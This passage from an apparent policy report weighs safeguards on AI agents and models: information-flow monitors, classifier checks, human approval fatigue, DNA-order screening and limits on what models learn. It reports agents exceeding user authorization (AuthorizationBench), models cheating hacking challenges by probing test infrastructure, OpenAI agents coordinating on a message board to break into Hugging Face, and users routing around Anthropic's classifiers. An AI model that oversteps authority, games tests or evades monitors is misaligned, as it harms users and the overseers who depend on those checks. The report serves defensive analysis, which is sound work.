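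Sistla and colleagues write rules on operations and prove which states those rules allow. One of their seven computer-checked guarantees is that, on any run that starts without secret data, no permitted sequence of operations brings such data into the material the model reads. This approach is useful because nobody has to think of the sequences in advance, but it doesn't help with harm that depends on meaning, such as sabotage in a program that the agent may edit. When they analyzed what Tether can't yet model, they judged that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other were beyond any formal monitor, because checking them would require understanding the content.

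Anthropic checks its coding agent's actions with a classifier that is a language model, so it can read content. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is told to judge an action's real effect, not the text of the command, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. In tests by Sistla and colleagues, it still missed attacks inside scripts whose behavior wasn't apparent from the command line. When they gave it their full policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also slightly fewer attacks (89.2%).

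Actions are hard to define, but that is no reason to prefer a prompt filter, because there are far more ways to ask for a deletion than operations that perform one.

### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose the provider adopts the 99% rule, and a faulty clean-up job then deletes 1% of the remaining records every night. Each deletion leaves 99% of the previous day's records, so the check allows it. After 69 nights, about half of the records are gone (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). If the check also required at least 95% of the records from a month ago to remain, it would stop the job on the sixth night. The check therefore needs data about past states, and somebody has to decide what data to keep and for how long.

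For confidential data, the usual form of memory is an information-flow label, which marks how sensitive something is. Suppose the labels, from lowest to highest, are public, internal, sensitive and secret, and let T be the highest label on anything the agent has read so far. A simple version has three rules:

- when the agent reads something with label ℓ, T becomes the higher of T and ℓ;
- when it writes to a file with label m, the file's label becomes the higher of m and T;
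- when it tries to send something outside the company, the check allows this only if T is public.

The label stays with the data through any number of copies. Some monitors instead keep a list of past events and search back a fixed number of steps, so they can't trace data through a longer chain.

Because these labels rise easily and rarely fall, the check can block harmless actions. Suppose the agent looks up a customer's address, which makes T sensitive. Later, the user asks it to post the shop's new opening hours on the public website. The check blocks the post, although the opening hours contain nothing about any customer. T records what could have influenced the agent's text, because nobody can inspect the model to establish what actually did. Similarly, if an ordinary program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even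 if the two are unrelated.

Tether wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. In 17 of these, the agent had used a command such as a search through every folder, which opened files marked secret or sensitive along the way. System calls show that a program opened a file, but not whether anyone used what was in it. Sistla and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of the method. (Most of the other blocks, 50 of the 74, were for changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and a user might well have wanted to know about those.)

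Finer labels help. Tether doesn't raise T when a program copies one file to another without showing the contents to the agent. Many systems also allow declassification, in which someone with the right authority lowers a label. This works but requires asking a person.

Even a good monitor could produce many such requests. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches every attack and wrongly blocks 4.7% of harmless runs, as Tether did on its benchmarks, would block 100 attacks and about 4,700 harmless runs out of 100,000, or about 47 harmless runs for every attack.

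Even a refusal can reveal information. If a check refuses to open a particular personnel record, whoever asked may learn that the record exists and that somebody thought it worth protecting. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that labels miss this because a refusal returns no data for them to follow. Sistla and colleagues proved that a refused action in Tether leaves every label unchanged. Chinaei proposes recording the refusal and treating the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. He acknowledges that this will mark some innocent calls, and he tested it on only three scenarios. A provider could also give the same uninformative reply to every refused request, though an honest agent would then find it harder to work out what it had done wrong.

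### Permitted and still unwanted

An agent can also take an action that its permissions allow and that harms nobody, but that its user didn't want. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark AuthorizationBench to measure how often this happens. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

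Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The test environment is designed so that the agent can take such actions but doesn't need them to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but volunteers no information.

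Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97.

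Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They overstepped more often under ordinary task pressures than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% versus 17.6% on matched pairs of tasks). Of all the oversteps, 36.6% were in tasks where the unauthorized action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a safeguard that checks only for harmful actions would not stop them.

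Zhang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. All of its tasks are based on cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and they contain the kind of pressure that led to it, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. But the benchmark may also miss some violations, because it counts only the unauthorized actions listed for each task and its tasks are short.

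Some of these oversteps are easy to prevent with read-only access, which would have kept the agent from posting on the forum. But a user who sometimes wants the agent to post has to grant that permission, and the forum then can't separate wanted replies from unwanted ones. Software developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly describe agents that stayed inside the workspace they had permission to use and still did more than anyone had asked.

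Anthropic's classifier is designed to determine whether the user authorized each action. An early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

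An agent could instead ask the user. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may still not be the cause, since an agent that notices a boundary is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it.

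### Customers who approve the fraud

Asking a person to approve an action works only if their answer reflects what they would want if they knew the facts. For example, a fraudster phones a bank customer, claims to work for the bank, and says that the customer's savings are in danger and must be moved to a new account. The customer opens the app, reads the correct amount and payee, and approves the payment. A payment code tied to those details lets the bank correctly confirm that the customer authorized the payment, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

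Customers elsewhere in Europe bear most of the losses from credit transfer fraud, but since October 2024 British banks have generally had to refund people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer. They must refund up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. British losses from this kind of fraud fell by about 2% in 2024, to about £450 million, and the number of cases fell by about a fifth. These figures are weak evidence about the rule, because it was in force for less than three months of the year and many banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code.

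A refund gives the receiving bank a reason to ask why a new account is collecting other people's savings, although it doesn't stop anyone from approving a payment. Previously, the bank lost little when a stranger sent money to one of its customers by mistake. This second check relies on evidence that the paying customer doesn't have. Customers who expect a refund may take less care, and the British rule has an exception for gross negligence.

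An agent can mislead an approver in much the same way without intending to, by giving a confident but mistaken account of what a command will do. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's explanations from the session record before its classifier reads it. A person who approves an agent's request could also benefit from a description that comes from the service rather than the agent.

### People who stop reading

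Many products rely on a person's approval anyway. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems and four plugins that ask for approval while the agent is working, which makes such requests one of the two most common kinds of safeguard in the industry.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, up from 93% in an earlier figure. These rates don't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most of the requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the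 dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in someone else's test environment, where they had nothing to lose from a bad command. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

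*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly review code from AI agents approve more of it over time. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, another coding agent. The same reviewers became more lenient towards several agents by similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers changed, though the agents may all have improved at once.

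Some people stop answering the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorizes whatever the script contains.

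These habits also affect systems that learn from a user's past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. A product that treats inattentive approvals as a sign of trust will ask for approval less and less often.

The invented company's administrators could fail in the same way. The earlier calculation assumed that they approve 5% of mistaken deletions, which gave a rate of permanent loss of one case in 10,000. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would approve 86.4%, and the rate would rise to 0.864 × 0.10 × 0.02, or about one in 580. The seven-day delay and the separate copy would then provide nearly all of the protection.

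However, an administrator who gets one such request a month is in a different position from a developer who gets a hundred a day. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but they evidently read them. Several products now ask for approval only of a whole plan, or only of actions that leave a restricted area, and leave the rest to software. But approving a plan also approves individual steps that nobody has looked at.

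In simulations, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that showing fewer approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter, since approval gives no protection against actions that don't trigger a prompt. Limiting the number of prompts also helps against an attacker who keeps sending requests until somebody gives in. For one type of simulated approver, limits cut this attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60% in most designs, though real people may behave differently.

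Experienced users seem to be settling on another way to supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. This is sensible for reversible work that takes an hour, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone nine seconds after the agent's request.

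### When the output is advice

Checks on tool calls rely on the system itself taking the harmful action. When a model answers a question, it produces only text, and any harm comes later from what someone else does. The AI company can run classifiers for biological content on its own traffic, but it can't control what a reader does with an answer or with a model that runs elsewhere. The next step that anyone can check may be a purchase from a company outside the AI industry.

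For biological weapons, one such step is ordering synthetic DNA. Specialised companies routinely make DNA to order for laboratories. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The screening works the same way whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, which makes it, in this report's terms, an action safeguard for the sale of dangerous sequences.

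American companies began nucleic acid screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed what the technology could do. In April 2024, the White House made buying from screening suppliers a condition of federal research funding in the life sciences, but relied mainly on the suppliers' own statements that they complied.

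A policy dated November 5, 2026 replaces that framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must send orders through a NIST-verified screening service, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

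It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so a check on deliveries is useless. The machine itself must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under set conditions. This puts the check where the DNA is made, much as the cloud provider's check goes in the routine that deletes a database.

The gaps are mostly in who and what the policy covers. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays further concerns that experts raised with *Science*. The rules for synthesizers apply to new machines, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use. The policy applies only in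 the United States. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and isn't certain to get the money.

Two bills in Congress aim to close the gap for private buyers, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favor of legal requirements, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make the DNA. AI developers have an obvious reason to want screening, since it would also catch some of what their own classifiers miss and other companies would pay for it. The DNA companies' support is more significant because they would have to do the screening. They already compete with firms that save money by skipping it.

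Other governments are also moving toward screening. The European Commission has included it in a draft biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also describes initiatives in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Even optimists don't expect complete coverage soon. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

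Even if every DNA supplier screened its orders, people could still obtain a dangerous pathogen in other ways. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that researchers can modify DNA in many ways that don't involve making it from scratch. If the action to prevent is an outbreak, screening orders therefore safeguards only one channel. Gronvall considers screening necessary, but she would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pathogen from any source, including nature.

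## What channel safeguards still contribute

An AI company can't inspect a DNA order or stop a bank transfer, but it can read the requests sent to its own models. It may learn about a harmful project weeks before anyone else has an action to check. Reading requests is also cheap. Anthropic's newer weapons classifier adds about 1% to computing costs, and a rule in a system prompt adds almost nothing.

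### Early warnings and records

In an influence operation, someone tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Social media companies usually notice such operations once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic can sometimes catch the planning and writing. In one case from its September threat report, a French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake local news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Readers had no obvious way to connect the sites, but they shared hosting, and investigators traced them all to one Claude account. Anthropic banned the account and gave other companies the details they needed to find the sites.

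Few real people seem to have read the articles, but this is weak evidence that the ban worked, because most of the influence operations Anthropic found had drawn little genuine attention. The ones that reached many people mostly did so through state media with established audiences.

Account records can also reveal harm that no single message shows. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. Its system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-playing product, so a filter that read one conversation at a time would have found little to flag. But most of the studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch.

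Bans leave records that help identify the next account. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but his program always requested the same batch of 15 headlines and three stories. Anthropic expects him to return and has built detection for his habits. In another case, a reseller's new account had a random email address, but its logins came through the same proxies as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

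A blocked request can start an investigation too. In May 2026, a classifier blocked every exchange in which someone sought help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated anyway, partly because the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks and informed other AI companies and governments.

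The operator returned within days. The platform's developer also set the platform up to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models and added a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. The block gave investigators a valuable lead but didn't stop the research.

Records are useful only if the company keeps them and somebody acts on them. Some of the platform's traffic went through services that don't store data. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

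### Moving people to a worse path

Displacement can still reduce harm if the new path is less useful. A researcher in an unsupported region spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the company's weakest. Anthropic estimates that the models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

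Suppose a safeguard blocks a group of people, and half of them switch to another model that gives them a fifth as much help. The safeguard has then removed 90% of the help the group would have received, even though half of the group still gets some help.

A channel safeguard helps less if an equally good substitute for that channel exists. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu may therefore have got much of what it wanted despite Fable's safeguards.

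When the information itself is harmful, classifiers are often the developer's last control, but they have to let a lot of dual-use science through. Anthropic describes two projects on venoms and toxins, with uses ranging from painkillers to paralysing agents. Its biology classifier largely allowed this work by design, because it targets help for novices who want to make known weapons.

A company can't tell from the text of such a request whether the work is legitimate, so it helps to know who is asking. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on people and institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse. These programmes will have the usual weaknesses of accounts, including stolen keys, but a company can check a few thousand scientists much more carefully than millions of customers.

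### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

The strongest measured result for a channel safeguard comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while trying to exploit a software flaw. The baseline used the short, generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to test its research models. With a production harness and system prompt, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

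This is a very large effect for a change that takes so little work. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell from the result how much the wording contributed. OpenAI also writes only that the rate "could fall", without saying how much smaller the effect was in other conditions.

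The number of remaining cases depends on how many agents are running. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, reports that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly, about seven would have taken part.

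Seven might have been enough, since a single agent founded the main message board. But the attack might also never have started, because most of the agents joined a project that others had begun. Suppose that an experiment of this size normally produces two agents that would found a board, and that the production prompt reduces this to an average of 0.02. A board would then appear in about one experiment in 50. That is reassuring for one experiment, but a company that runs one every week should still expect a board about once a year. (The figures for founders are made up.)

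Stricter prompts helped less in another study. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, so some of it may have moved to a path that is harder to defend.

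It isn't clear why OpenAI's reduction was so much larger. The harness may have produced much of it, or models may identify breaking into someone else's system as wrong more easily than they identify looking up an answer as wrong. Either way, the reduction applies only with the production harness and prompt. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that had neither.

### How layers add up

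OpenAI now wants several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. For example, it isolates high-risk code from the network at the sandbox and again at the surrounding cluster. The case for layering is strong if the controls are independent. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests together let only 1% through (0.10 × 0.10), but if both miss the same requests, 10% still get through.

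Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that neither check can recognise, and that each check misses about 5.3% of the others, which brings its total to 10%. If the remaining errors are independent, the pair misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

A third check of the same kind would reduce this only to about 5.0%. A check that uses different evidence, such as the account's history or the action's effect, might detect the disguised requests and lower it much further.

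Unguarded paths set a similar limit, as an earlier calculation showed. If u is the share of harmful attempts that take a path with no check, and m is now the share of the other attempts that the checks miss, the total missed is

u + (1 − u)m.

With u at 5% and m at 1%, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.95%. No filter can bring it below u.

An action safeguard behind the filters lowers the failure rate because it also checks the attempts that bypassed them. If it misses 5% of what reaches it, the total falls to 0.0595 × 0.05, or about 0.3%. Without filters, the same action safeguard would let through 5% of attempts. The filters therefore still cut the remaining failures by a factor of about 17, even though one path bypasses them.

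That calculation assumes independent errors and attempts that don't switch paths. If every blocked attempt switches, the action safeguard has to handle everything alone.

### Controls inside the model

A model's training to refuse harmful requests stays with it in every product that uses it. Gaps in what it has learned stay too, so developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 because it planned to publish the model's weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding.

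Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The removal made a difference by that limited standard, because without it the released model would have beaten DeepSeek's.

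So much ability probably remained because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming and reasoning. In its research on distillation, Anthropic similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous cyber and biological abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject.

A missing skill has an advantage over a refusal because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a bad request. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by British and American government institutes. Someone with K3.1 Pro's weights could train it on the missing material, but they would need the data and enough hardware for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

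The removal affects everyone, including organisations that want to find flaws in their own software, a use that AsiaOne notes is one of Moonshot's arguments for open models. It also can't be relaxed for a verified customer. A filter on a hosted service can partly avoid both drawbacks. The removal also covers only the paths that run through this one model, so an attacker can download DeepSeek's instead.

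### How to divide the effort

An action safeguard should come first when a single failure would be very harmful or irreversible, a few operations can cause it, and someone controls the point where those operations take effect. Channel safeguards may be enough when each failure does little damage, people can undo it, and most of those blocked will give up.

A rough calculation helps with cases in between. Let N be the number of harmful attempts a year, r the share that gets past the channel safeguards, L the loss from each success, and a the share that the action safeguard would miss. It is worth adding if its yearly cost, including the time people spend on approvals, is less than

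N × r × L × (1 − a).

Suppose a company expects ten dangerous deletion requests a year, its filters miss 5.95%, and each loss would cost $2 million. An action safeguard that misses 5% would save about $1.13 million a year. Now suppose that a forum receives 10,000 spam posts a year, its filters also miss 5.95%, and each post that gets through costs $5 to clean up. The same kind of safeguard would save about $2,800, which wouldn't pay for a person to approve every post. (These figures are invented.)

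The least certain number is usually r, because it includes paths that nobody has found. If most of the conditions on the earlier rerouting checklist hold, setting r close to 1 is safer, as though the channel safeguards weren't there. The forum would then save about $47,500, which might justify an automatic check on every post but probably still not a human reviewer.

| Harm | Put effort here first | What else helps |
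|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a live database or its backups | Approval and a delay in the routine that deletes | Narrow credentials, and filters that leave fewer bad requests for people to judge |
| A large payment to a new recipient | Approval tied to the amount and recipient | Account monitoring for signs of fraud |
| Spam and other reversible nuisances | Rate limits, filters and bans | Tools for removing what gets through |
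| Instructions for a known weapon | Classifiers on every deployment of the model | Checks on materials, such as DNA orders |
| Advanced dual-use biology | Verified access and stored records | Classifiers for the most dangerous content |
| Hacking with a published model | Limits on what the model learns before release | Fixes and access checks on the systems that attackers target |

A small company can't add an approval step to its cloud provider's deletion routine, but it can ask whether the provider offers one, keep a copy of its data with someone else, and find out which of its credentials can delete the original. Spending an afternoon on these steps will probably protect the data better than spending it rewording the agent's instructions.
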